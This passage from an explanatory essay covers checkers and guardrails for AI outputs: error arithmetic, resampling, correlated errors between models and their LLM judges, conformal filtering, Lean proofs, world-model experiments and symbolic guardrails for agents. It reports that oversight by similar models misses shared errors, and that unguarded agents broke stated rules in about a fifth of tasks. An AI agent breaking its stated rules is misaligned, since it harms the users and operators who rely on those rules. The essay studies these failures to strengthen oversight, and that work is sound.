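The formula is simpler in terms of odds, meaning wrong outputs divided by correct ones. Checking multiplies the odds of an error by *m*/(1 − *f*). For this checker that is 0.21, so it cuts the odds to about a fifth for either assistant. A checker could make up for the weaker assistant only if it were much better. To bring the error rate among that assistant's released orders down to 2.3%, it could miss only 2.2% of wrong orders.

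If the clinic will accept one wrong order in 1,000, the checker can miss up to 0.86% of the stronger assistant's errors but must miss less than 0.1% of the weaker one's. To confirm a miss rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence, the clinic would need to test the checker on about 3,000 orders it knows to be wrong, and the checker would have to catch every one.

### Trying again until something passes

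When a checker rejects an output, the wrapper can use *resampling*, which means asking the model for new outputs until one passes. Given enough computing time, this might seem to let a poor model match a good one.

If each attempt is independent and has the same chance of being wrong, resampling does not change the error rate among released outputs. Let *a* be the chance that an attempt passes, so *a* = *em* + (1 − *e*)(1 − *f*). The chance that the first *k* − 1 attempts fail the check and attempt *k* is wrong but passes is (1 − *a*)<sup>*k*−1</sup>*em*. Summing over all *k* gives *em*/*a*, the original formula.

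The share of wrong orders among those reaching the pharmacy therefore stays at 2.3% for the stronger assistant and 17.4% for the weaker one. But because every request now eventually results in an order that passes the checker, the number of wrong orders from the weaker assistant rises from 100 to 174 per 1,000 requests.

Resampling can help indirectly by making a stricter checker practical. Suppose engineers can adjust the checker so that it misses only 2% of errors but rejects 60% of correct orders. That rejection rate would be unacceptable with a single attempt per order. With resampling, the weaker assistant gets an order through after about five attempts on average, and 4.8% of the released orders are wrong. This works only if the checker is adjustable, unlike a fixed set of software tests, and can tell good orders from bad ones well enough to reach such a setting.

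Real tasks also differ in difficulty, which makes resampling worse than the simple calculation suggests. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) studies this effect on short programming tasks. The researchers had language models write up to 1,000 programs per task and used the tests that come with each task as the checker. They then ran the passing programs on a much larger set of hidden tests and treated those that passed both sets as correct.

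One task asked for a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. A program that wrongly converted decimals to whole numbers passed the ordinary tests, because those tests contained only whole numbers. Resampling cannot fix this gap, because the checker will accept the same bug on every attempt.

Stroebl and colleagues estimated that 58% of tasks were easy for Llama 3.1 8B and 42% were hard. They also estimated that the tests passed 25% of wrong programs and never rejected a correct one. The table applies the formula to these estimates.

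| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's error rate | 13% | 87% | 44% |
| Programs that pass on the first attempt | 90% | 35% | 67% |
| Errors among released programs, one attempt | 3.6% | 63% | 16% |
| Errors among released programs, retrying until one passes | 3.6% | 63% | 28% |

Within each kind of task, retrying doesn't change the share of released programs that are correct. But on a single attempt, the tests reject most programs for hard tasks, so most released programs are for easy ones. Retrying lets programs for hard tasks through as well, and most of those are wrong. A rejection is evidence that the task is hard, so there is reason to trust the next attempt less.

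Stroebl and colleagues found that weaker models got more wrong programs past the same tests, and that several could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, the best model in the study, even with unlimited attempts. They speculate that weaker models have less "true understanding" of the tasks. That may be right, but the formula predicts the same pattern even if the tests miss an equal share of every model's errors, because weaker models make more errors.

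They also considered the harm done by released errors. If a wrong program does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, the best policy for each of the four models they tested this way was to stop after five attempts or fewer. When the harm was great enough, the best number of attempts was zero. By the same calculation, the clinic's weaker assistant, with an error rate of 17.4%, does more harm than good if the harm from a wrong order is more than 4.75 times the benefit of a correct one, which it easily could be in medicine.

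These experiments used models from 2024 and earlier, and the size of the effect varied. With more attempts, the error rate rose steeply for Llama 3.1 70B but slowly for the Code Llama models, and the researchers could not explain the difference. The basic limit doesn't depend on the models, though. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* that more sampling can reduce random variation but may leave a shared systematic error unchanged.

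### Why misses cluster

The checker's miss rate is an average over different kinds of error, so it depends on which kinds the model makes. The discussion so far has treated it as a fixed property of the checker.

Suppose the clinic's checker is a second language model, and both models learned about metformin mostly from the same textbooks. If the books leave out the advice to stop metformin around a contrast scan, the assistant will order the drug and the checker will approve the order. If both models read the same out-of-date eGFR, they will both treat failing kidneys as healthy, even if they were trained differently. The checker's miss rate for errors like these is close to 100%.

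Suppose half of the stronger assistant's errors are of this shared kind. The checker misses all of those and 20% of the rest, so it misses 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 20% = 60% of errors overall. Out of 1,000 orders, 60 wrong ones and 855 correct ones reach the pharmacy, which makes the error rate there 6.6% instead of 2.3%. The clinic would get the same error rate from an assistant that is wrong 25% of the time and a checker that shares none of its mistakes.

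A clinic could easily overlook this. If it tests the checker by planting errors in good orders, such as a misplaced decimal point or the wrong unit, it may measure a miss rate of 20% and expect 2.3%. The relevant miss rate is for errors the assistant actually makes.

A better model can also raise the checker's miss rate. Suppose an upgrade removes every error that the assistant doesn't share with the checker. The assistant's error rate halves to 5%, but the checker misses all the remaining errors, so every alarm it raises is false. The error rate at the pharmacy falls only from 6.6% to 5.2%.

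### How alike the errors are

Software engineers met this problem long before language models. In the 1980s, some safety-critical projects used N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs to the same specification and the system uses the majority output. The method depends on the teams making different mistakes. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether they do in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities independently wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar readings whether to launch a missile interceptor. Knight and Leveson ran each version on a million random inputs.

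Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as expected if the programs had failed independently. A later analysis by Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) found that some programmers had made equivalent mistakes in the hard parts of the problem, while others had made different mistakes that caused failures on the same awkward inputs. So programs can fail together even when their programmers neither copy from each other nor reason alike.

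Language models have much more in common than those students did, since their developers train them on overlapping text with similar methods. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models choose the same wrong answer, using two large sets of multiple-choice answers. One set covered 71 models and about 14,000 questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, against 33% for random choices. The other set covered 349 models on questions that mostly had ten options, and the rate was 42%, against 13% for random choices.

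Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar mistakes. Accurate models also had more errors in common than poor ones, even when their companies and designs differed. In one odd case, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although neither company has announced any connection between them.

Errors in the answer keys may explain part of this agreement. If a key is wrong, the researchers will count two models that both give the true answer as sharing a mistake, and this would happen more often with accurate models. Wrong keys are unlikely to explain the whole result, because nearly all pairs of models, including pairs of weak ones, agreed more than chance would predict.

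Kim and colleagues then used some of the models as judges. A judge answers each question itself and marks another model's answer as correct if the two match. It passes a wrong answer whenever it has made the same mistake, and rejects a correct answer whenever its own is wrong. As a result, each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, and underrated more accurate ones.

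Suppose a judge is wrong on half of the questions that the model gets wrong, because those questions are harder. If it picks the same wrong option as the model in 60% of the cases where both are wrong, it misses 30% of the model's errors. If the judge were instead wrong on 20% of all questions, independently of the model, and chose its wrong options at random, it would miss less than 7%.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, asked judges to mark free-text answers as right or wrong without seeing the correct answer, which is closer to how companies use them. Their measure of similarity builds on an older one, called error consistency:

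*k* = (*c*<sub>obs</sub> − *c*<sub>exp</sub>) / (1 − *c*<sub>exp</sub>).

Here *c*<sub>obs</sub> is the share of questions on which two models are both right or both wrong, and *c*<sub>exp</sub> is the share expected by chance if the models had the same accuracies but were independent. Two independent models that are each 90% accurate would match on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of questions. If they match on 91%, then *k* = (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5, halfway between independent and identical. Goel and colleagues refined this measure to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to account for each model's confidence.

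Goel and colleagues found that nine judge models, tested on more than 8,000 questions, gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this correlation is legitimate, because better models deserve higher scores and also resemble good judges. But after controlling for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65 for every judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama did better on the multiple-choice version of the same questions, by 51% to 41%. The study also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

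Adding more checkers doesn't solve this if they miss the same errors. Suppose the clinic gives its stronger assistant a second checker with the same miss and false alarm rates, and an order needs both approvals. If the two miss independently, they both miss only 4% of wrong orders, and the share of orders reaching the pharmacy that are wrong falls from 2.3% to 0.5%. If the second misses exactly what the first misses, that share rises slightly to 2.4%, because the extra false alarms remove correct orders. A second checker is more useful when it fails for different reasons. A symbolic guardrail, for example, shares no training data with the model, and vehicle engineers look for guards that use different sensors or methods from the main system.

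### Deleting the doubtful parts

A checker can also remove the doubtful parts of an answer and release the rest. Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto developed a version of this approach with a statistical guarantee in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (2024). Their method splits an answer into separate claims and gives each a confidence score, for instance based on how often the claim recurs when the model answers the same question repeatedly. It then deletes every claim that scores below a threshold.

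The guarantee comes from how the threshold is set. People check the claims in a sample of answers to similar questions. For each answer, the software finds the lowest threshold that would have left only true claims. With 99 such answers and a target of 90%, it sorts the 99 thresholds and uses the 90th smallest. If the next question comes from the same source as the sample, the lowest threshold that works for its answer is equally likely to fall anywhere in the order. So there is at least a 90% chance that the chosen threshold leaves only true claims.

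This holds for any model and any scoring method, however bad, because an empty answer contains no false claims. The quality of the model determines how much text can be kept. In the worst case, the scores carry no information and the claims are independent. A model that gets 99% of its claims right can then keep ten claims per answer, because the chance that all ten are true is 0.99<sup>10</sup>, or just over 90%. A model that gets 95% right can keep two. A model that gets 80% right must return an empty answer at least half the time, even if it never writes more than one claim. Informative scores improve all these figures, but a score that reliably separates true claims from false ones requires knowledge of the subject in the model or the scorer.

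In Mohri and Hashimoto's tests, the method reached guarantees of 80–90% and kept most of the original text. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) pointed out in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* that the guarantee is an average over all questions, so a medical assistant could meet a 90% target overall while being much less reliable on rare diseases. They also developed versions of the method that adapt to the topic and delete fewer true claims.

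Reasoning is also difficult to filter because a step in an argument may depend on one that the method has deleted. In *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, Rubin-Toles and colleagues (2025) kept a step only together with the steps that support it. On mathematics problems, they reached 90% factuality under this stricter standard and kept at least 80% of the claims. That is a good result, but the models were already fairly competent at these problems.

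A 90% guarantee is far too weak for drug orders, and a stronger one needs more data. To guarantee 99.9%, the method needs at least 999 checked answers. With fewer, no threshold is high enough, so the method deletes everything. The guarantee also covers only the text that remains. If the method deletes a low-scoring warning about kidney function from an answer about metformin, the advice may be dangerous even though every remaining sentence is true.

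### When the checker almost never misses

Mathematics has a checker with a miss rate close to zero. In a *proof assistant*, people or programs write a proof in a formal language, and a computer checks every step. Lean is the most widely used proof assistant for AI-written proofs. As Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains, a small part of Lean called the kernel does the checking, using basic logical axioms. Bugs elsewhere in the system don't let a false proof through.

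When *m* is zero, the error rate among released outputs is also zero, whatever *e* is. As with proof-carrying code, nobody has to trust the source. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean code, more than anyone could read. The organisation that develops Lean ran it through the checker and reported the next day that it had "full confidence" in the proof.

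The kernel itself could have a bug, so programmers have written versions of it in several languages, reasoning that a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. Knight and Leveson's experiment is a reason not to rely too heavily on that argument. But a kernel is a small program with an exact specification, so separate versions are less likely to share mistakes than interceptor programs or medical judgements are.

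A more practical weakness is that Lean only confirms that the code proves the theorem stated in the code. Someone still has to check that this is the theorem the paper claims to prove. In October 2026 a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge reported a mismatch of this kind in OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, the Lean code did not correspond to the written paper. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The result therefore probably stands, but readers would have been wrong to treat the Lean check as verification of the paper's argument.

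OpenAI's next release shows what happens both with and without such a checker. On October 6, 2026, the company published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with results on 372 problems. Many, but fewer than half, came with Lean code. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a formal proof. In November, the Xena Project, which promotes the use of Lean among mathematicians, estimated that about 45% of the papers did.

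The next day OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error broke an argument in one of them, which invalidated a construction that the other two relied on. It is unclear whether any of the three had Lean code, but they probably didn't have complete code for the withdrawn results, because Lean would have rejected a proof that depended on the wrong sign. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, in some cases to repair proofs, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

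Three withdrawals out of 722 are weak evidence of the error rate in the unformalised papers, since people had only had a day to look. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable and some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Checking them takes expert time. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London went through 30 number theory manuscripts, found seven relevant, and noted that only one had a formal proof.

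Alex Townsend of Cornell University argued that OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first. That would have been safer, but it would have held back more than half of the release, most of which was probably correct. In the formula's terms, publishing only what Lean has checked gives almost no misses but a very high false alarm rate, because it rejects every correct result that nobody has formalised yet.

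Models can now do much of that formalising. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes ten other results, released in August 2026. The same model found the results and wrote the Lean proofs. This is harmless as long as someone independent reads the formal statement, because Lean will reject a mistake in the proof even if the model repeats it when formalising. Using a language model as the judge would risk the shared errors that Kim and colleagues measured.

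Even a perfect checker doesn't help a model that cannot find the proof. A model that produces a correct proof once in 1,000 attempts needs about 1,000 attempts on average, and one that never produces a correct proof will never release anything, however long it runs. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant, so we can't tell from the release how often the model succeeded. Lean was available to everyone before October 2026, but most of those problems had stayed open because nobody had a proof for it to check.

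## Experiments on whether valid outputs show an accurate internal model

Researchers have tested whether a model whose outputs nearly always pass a check also understands its domain. They train neural networks on domains whose structure they know completely, such as a street map or a board game, and compare what the networks have learned with the actual structure. The theorem of Richens and colleagues gives some support for inferring understanding from success, but only for agents that succeed at a wide range of long goals, which is much harder than passing a check.

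### Places with the same legal moves

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies domains that a finite automaton can describe. In these domains, the current state determines which moves are legal, and each legal move leads to exactly one next state.

"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" proves that a model has recovered the whole automaton if it allows exactly the legal next moves after every possible history. But a model that comes very close to this may have recovered nothing. In the paper's example, a version of Connect 4, two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random represents nothing about the board. Yet if each column holds 1,000 discs, the program's move is legal in more than 99% of positions, because few positions have a full column.

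Testing a model on sequences of moves is more informative than testing it on single moves. For example, suppose a robot starts in room 1 of a row of four rooms and can move left or right. It can go either way from both room 2 and room 3, so a test of single moves cannot show whether a model distinguishes the two. But two moves to the right are legal from room 2, while from room 3 the second move hits the wall.

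The Myhill–Nerode theorem, from the 1950s, generalizes this. Two histories are equivalent if exactly the same continuations are legal after both, and the smallest automaton for the domain has one state for each group of equivalent histories. In the row of rooms, "right" and "right, right, left" are equivalent because both end in room 2. If two histories end in different states, some continuation is legal after one and illegal after the other, though that continuation may be long.

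Vafa and colleagues based two measurements on this theorem. *Compression* measures how often a model treats two histories alike when they lead to the same state. The software generates 30 continuations from the model after one history, then checks whether the model gives every step of each continuation a probability above 1% after the other history. If any continuation falls short, the model fails the test for that pair of histories.

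*Distinction* measures how well the model separates histories that lead to different states. Its *recall* is the share of true distinguishing continuations that the model identifies, and its *precision* is the share of continuations the model treats as distinguishing that actually are. The random Connect 4 player has a recall of zero because it accepts every continuation after every history.

### Taxi rides in Manhattan

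The main experiment used records of taxi rides. Software turned the pick-up and drop-off points into routes on a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, and wrote each route as a list of compass directions. The researchers trained transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, to predict the next direction. They trained one on 2.9 million shortest routes and another on 91 million random walks. A third, trained on shortest routes with simulated traffic, performed much like the first.

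In the detour tests, software replaced some of the model's turns with random legal ones, as if roads had been closed. The true map would score 100% on every line of the table.

| | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| Legal next turns | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| Compression | 10% | 50% |
| Distinction, precision | 35% | 99% |
| Distinction, recall | 20% | 100% |
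| Valid rides, no detours | 99% | 99% |
| Valid rides, detours at 1% of turns | 69% | 99% |
| Valid rides, detours at 10% of turns | 8% | 100% |
| Valid rides, detours at 75% of turns | 0% | 74% |

Both models were excellent by the usual standard. Nearly every turn was legal, and 97% of the first model's routes between new pairs of places were the shortest possible. But that model could hardly cope with detours. Its training routes averaged about 38 turns, so with detours at 1% of turns, roughly a third of rides should contain at least one. Roughly a third of rides failed, so a single detour was apparently enough to make most rides with a detour fail.

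The random-walk model was much more robust, though its success rate fell to 51% when the software replaced 75% of its turns with the legal turn to which it gave the lowest probability. Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by 6,400 of its routes. Their algorithm used real streets wherever it could and added a false one only when a route included a turn that doesn't exist. The resulting map had streets labelled north-west that headed east, and others that would have to be flyovers. As a control, they added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the model's errors, and the map drawn from these routes looked much more like Manhattan. They concluded that their transformers were very far from recovering the true street map.

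### A filter for legal turns

Suppose an engineer adds an output constraint that uses the real map to track the taxi's position and permit only legal turns. Nobody has reported running this experiment on these models, but the published results give a good idea of what would happen.

The filter would always prevent the taxi from driving through a building, but it would not supply a route. The taxi could circle the same block indefinitely and still pass every check.

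In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) re-examined the random-walk model. On rides between distant places, the model reached its destination 81% of the time and made an illegal turn on 8.5% of rides, so at least 10.5% of rides failed without an illegal turn for a filter to block. With frequent adverse detours, it succeeded on 63.1% of rides and made an illegal turn on 25.6%, so at least 11.3% failed without one. These failures occur partly because the model learned from random walks and tends to wander until it runs out of moves.

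Beckmann and colleagues also found that the network uses different mechanisms to keep turns legal and to head toward the destination. It represents the direction of the destination in what they call a goal compass. When they disabled the compass, the model became much worse at reaching distant places, but its turns stayed legal, so the filter would still accept them.

Filtering out illegal turns would also remove the evidence that something was wrong. The map-drawing algorithm adds a false street only at an illegal turn, so a map drawn from filtered routes would contain only real streets. Anyone who judged the system by its output might conclude that the transformer had learned an accurate map. The engineer could keep the evidence by logging every blocked turn, and a rise in blocked turns would be a useful warning. But the log would not include rides that failed without attempting an illegal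 turn.

There also seems to be little reason to keep the transformer. The filter already contains every street and the taxi's position, and an ordinary route-finding program needs little else to compute the shortest route. A car's brake guard is more worthwhile because it needs a much smaller model.

### Lost on an accurate map

Vafa and colleagues inferred the random-walk model's map from its routes. Beckmann and colleagues examined the network's *activations*, the numbers it computes as it runs, and came to a different conclusion. From the activations, they could identify the taxi's current intersection with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. They could also correctly predict which intersection a legal move would lead to for 89.2% of moves.

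Activations can contain information that the network never uses, so the researchers edited them to test whether the model uses its map. They replaced the representation of the taxi's intersection with that of an intersection next to the destination. In 93% of 200 test scenes, the model then chose the correct turn for the new intersection, compared with 8% when they inserted random intersections. This is strong evidence that the model navigates by its map.

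Its illegal turns came instead from overlapping representations, because the network packs thousands of intersections into a few hundred dimensions. When the signal for the true intersection weakens, the signal for another can exceed it, and the model may make a turn that is legal only at that other intersection. The true signal was especially weak late in long rides that were still far from the destination. Such moments made up 0.1% of all moments in ordinary rides and 5.4% in the test. Continually strengthening the true signal raised the share of rides without an illegal turn from 91.5% to 97.3%, and success with detours from 63.1% to 71.9%.

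In Zhu's framework, the random-walk model had a good domain model and an unreliable local model. The clinic's kidney check failed the same way when it applied the right threshold to a ten-month-old eGFR.

A low compression score is a sign that something goes wrong, but not necessarily that the network's map is faulty. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes that ended at the same intersection. The network had located the taxi correctly after both routes in every pair, yet 94 of the pairs failed the compression test. The failures arose later, when the continuations led into long and unusual rides.

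However, Beckmann and colleagues' methods could identify only 12.7% of the shortest-route model's intersections to the same standard, and the model completed none of their detour rides. So only one of the two models had an accurate map, although both almost always made legal turns.

Some of the original weakness also came from too little training. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on the same random walks for six passes through the data instead of one. It scored 65% on compression and completed 85% of rides that had random detours at 75% of turns. When they also trained the network to predict its own next internal state, again without checking outputs, the figures rose to 71% and 95%.

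Beckmann and colleagues also found that the model tends to represent intersections with the same legal turns similarly, so when it mistakes one for another, its next turn is often legal anyway. This protects the taxi from small mistakes, but a validator that checks legality will miss them.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) saw a similar result in Othello, a game in which two players place discs on a 64-square board. They took networks trained to predict moves and fine-tuned them to reproduce the current board. Even when a network got the board wrong, the legal moves on its reconstructed board often matched those on the real one. Training on next-move prediction rewards accuracy about legal moves most, and a validator of single moves also tests whether moves are legal.

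### Orbits without gravity

The same 2025 paper tested whether accurate predictions require a grasp of the laws behind them, using the history of astronomy as an analogy. Johannes Kepler could predict where planets would be by fitting ellipses to their orbits. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force of gravity, which also applies to things other than planets.

Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on the orbits in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, with an *R*² above 0.9999 (a measure of fit with a maximum of 1). A validator that compared predicted positions with real ones would have rejected very few predictions.

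They then trained the network further to output the force on each planet, giving it the true force at 1% of the points in our own solar system. Its predictions for the other points were poor. In a larger version of the test, they used software that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers. The software found a different formula for the network's predictions in each of five samples of solar systems, and none resembled Newton's law. One made the force depend on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. When a simple program with access to the true masses, positions and velocities made the predictions instead, the software found Newton's law for all five samples.

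*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes the failure to the way the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own random starting code. The network therefore had to learn which bins were neighbours, and it never learned this well enough to work out the distances it needed to compute gravity.

In a simplified version of the experiment, Liu and colleagues entered the coordinates as ordinary numbers, added noise during training so that the network learned to tolerate its own errors, and varied how many past positions it received. With two positions, its activations encoded the gravitational force almost exactly, with an *R*² of about 0.999. With 100, the *R*² for the force was about 0.9, but the activations now encoded the dimensions of the ellipse with an *R*² of about 0.998. The network given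 100 positions also made better predictions.

Both networks had an accurate internal model, one like Newton's and one like Kepler's. The Keplerian model was better for predicting planets, but it would be little help with a spacecraft that fires its engine and leaves its ellipse. Liu and colleagues suspect that only a Newtonian network would work in situations very unlike its training data, but they did not test this. As long as the planets keep to their orbits, checking predicted positions does not reveal that a network has learned only ellipses.

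### The claim that language models have no world model

Bloomfield and Rushby concluded their 2024 paper by saying that language models "have no world model at all" and are "therefore completely unpredictable". The experiments contradict that conclusion but are consistent with their earlier remark in the same paper that implicit models might emerge from the training data.

The taxi model is one counterexample, if transformers trained on compass directions count as language models. It has the same type of architecture as ordinary language models and learned the same way, by predicting the next item in a sequence. *From Tokens to States* (2026) cites work that found similar structure in a transformer trained only on Othello moves, whose activations encode the whole board with over 99% accuracy. It also cites a study that found representations of geographical space and calendar time in Llama-2,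 an ordinary language model. These findings show that the networks contain information about the world, but showing that a network uses the information requires an intervention like Beckmann and colleagues' edits.

Training data heavily affects whether a good model forms. Vafa and colleagues applied their 2024 tests to two Othello networks that had looked alike on older tests. The network trained on randomly generated games scored 98% on compression, while the one trained on championship games scored 0%. They also changed some of the networks' moves during play. At least 96% of the first network's games stayed legal however often they did this. For the second network, only 66% of games stayed legal when they changed 1% of its moves at random, and only 5% did when they changed 10%.

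Champions' games leave out most of the positions that random play reaches, and shortest routes leave out most of the wrong turns a taxi could take. Records of competent professional work may have the same gap. A hospital's files contain many well-managed cases but probably far fewer examples of how to recover after an odd decision.

Some evidence also supports Bloomfield and Rushby's side of the argument. The 2024 study tested eight language models on puzzles about how three people were seated. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a complete set of clues. But when two partial sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it treated them consistently only 21% of the time, and the best of the eight models did so 53% of the time.

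In 2025 Vafa and colleagues also tested three commercial reasoning models: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model 450 positions of a planet, with the force at ten of them, and asked for the remaining forces. Most of the answers were poor. This is weak evidence, because the test covered only five solar systems and the researchers did not tell the models that the numbers were forces. A model that can apply Newton's law could therefore have failed to use it here.

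The dispute is partly about what "world model" means. In *Agentic World Modeling*, Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that fields use the term so differently that their results are often not comparable. They distinguish predicting one step from simulating many steps while obeying the domain's rules. The shortest-route taxi model did very well at the first and, after a detour, very badly at the second, so researchers could cite it as proof for or against a world model depending on which ability they meant.

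Bloomfield and Rushby's phrase "completely unpredictable" is also too strong. Beckmann and colleagues traced 93.5% of the random-walk model's illegal turns to four types of failure and identified the conditions that make them likely. But this required a complete street map, full access to the network and a research project devoted to one small model. An engineer who has none of these cannot predict when an implicit model will fail, and so cannot base a safety argument on it. Bloomfield and Rushby's advice to put external safeguards around such models therefore still holds.

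### Beyond maps and games

All these designs depend on researchers knowing the correct answers. Manhattan's street map has a finite number of intersections, and each legal turn leads to only one of them, so software can compute which continuations are legal from any intersection. Medicine can't be modeled this way, because nobody can list all the states a patient may be in, the same drug helps one patient and harms another, and doctors disagree about which next steps are acceptable. Reading a model's activations has a similar limit, because researchers must decide what to look for and need correct labels to find it.

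None of these studies examined the internals of a frontier commercial model. The commercial models they tested through prompts date from 2025 or earlier and have since been replaced, so the low scores on seating puzzles and orbits are poor evidence about the models a hospital would use today. The warning against inferring an accurate internal model from valid outputs still applies, because the shortest-route model's outputs were almost always legal even though it lacked an accurate map.

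A clinic could still use small versions of the two measurements to test an AI assistant. To test compression, it could use two charts that describe the same patient in different words, which should lead to the same prescription. A test of distinction could use two charts for a patient on metformin that differ only in an eGFR of 24 or 52, which should lead to different decisions about the drug. The clinic would need only pairs of charts on which its doctors agree, not an automaton. It should test the assistant's drafts before they reach any validator, since a working kidney check would block metformin at an eGFR of 24 even if the assistant had not distinguished between the charts.

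## Experiments that add guardrails to AI agents

The studies of maps and games measured what a network had learned when no output constraint was correcting it. Other researchers have added constraints to finished models, which is closer to what companies do. Most of their experiments involve AI agents, which are language models that act by calling *tools*, such as a program that cancels a booking or orders a drug. A guardrail can check each tool call before the wrapper carries it out.

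### Turning written rules into code

In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026), Hong, She and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University tested symbolic guardrails on three benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). The agent handles airline bookings in τ²-Bench, acts as a car's voice assistant in CAR-bench and works with electronic medical records in MedAgentBench. The airline and car benchmarks come with written rules. For example, the airline agent may not cancel a trip that the passenger has already partly flown. MedAgentBench has no written rules, so the researchers had language models write some, partly through an automated hazard analysis.

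They set aside sentences that only gave information or that no agent could act on, which left 126 requirements. They judged that ordinary program logic could enforce 93 of these (74%): 42 of 51 for the airline, 17 of 18 for the car and 34 of 57 for medical records.

Most of the 93 enforceable rules need only a check on a tool call's inputs. For instance, the wrapper confirms that a ticket belongs to the customer before cancelling it. Checks like this cover 81% of the airline rules, 65% of the car rules and 47% of the medical ones. Three other simple methods bring the total across all three areas to 95%. The wrapper can reject badly formed outputs, ask the user for confirmation instead of leaving that to the model, or show a fixed message in place of one the model writes. Only five rules, all medical, require the wrapper to track the order of actions or where a piece of information came from.

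The 74% may not carry over to other agents. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 benchmarks for agent safety and security and found that 61% gave the agent no rules. Another 24% gave only vague goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe". The airline and car benchmarks are among only five that state general rules precisely enough to check, and all five are for agents with a narrow job. However, the researchers considered only six types of guardrail, and they regard the 74% as a lower bound for the rules they studied.

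### Violations and completed tasks

Hong and colleagues then ran agents with and without the guardrails. Both sets of agents had all the rules in their instructions, so the comparison shows what enforcing the rules adds to stating them. The agents used GPT-4o or GPT-5, which OpenAI has since replaced, and another language model played the user.

| Benchmark and model | Tasks with a violation, no guardrails | Tasks with a violation, guardrails | Tasks completed, no guardrails | Tasks completed, guardrails |
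|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 0% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 0% | 68% | 70% |
| Car, GPT-5 | 21% | 0% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records, GPT-5 | 23% | 0% | 59% | 67% |
| Medical records with hostile users, GPT-5 | 62% | 0% | not measured | not measured |

The table shows zero violations in the guarded runs because the researchers used the same guardrail code to decide which tool calls to block and to count violations. In the unguarded runs, the code recorded forbidden calls without blocking them. In the guarded runs, the wrapper rejected every call the code flagged, so no violation the code could recognise got through. If a programmer had translated a rule into code wrongly, the mistake would affect both the guardrail and the measurement, and the table would not show it.

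CAR-bench's own score for following the rules rose from 83% to 97%. This score provides a partly independent check because it relies partly on a language model as judge. The remaining 3% could be violations of the one rule that code could not enforce, faults in the guardrails, or mistakes by the judge.

Without guardrails, GPT-5 broke at least one rule in about a fifth of ordinary tasks, even though its instructions included every rule. That figure includes some calls that the researchers counted as unsafe because the agent could not supply the information needed to check them. In another 10% of GPT-5's airline tasks, the researchers could not tell whether the agent had broken a rule.

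Agents completed a larger share of tasks with guardrails in every comparison, though the airline gains are too small to rule out chance. The airline benchmark has only 50 tasks, and GPT-5's improvement there amounts to one task. On the medical records benchmark, part of the gain made up for a loss caused by changing the agent's tools. The agent completed 64% of tasks in the original design, where it writes its own database requests, 59% when it had a separate tool for each kind of request, and 67% when those tools also had guardrails. The results are good evidence that these guardrails did no serious harm to usefulness, and weaker evidence that they improved it.

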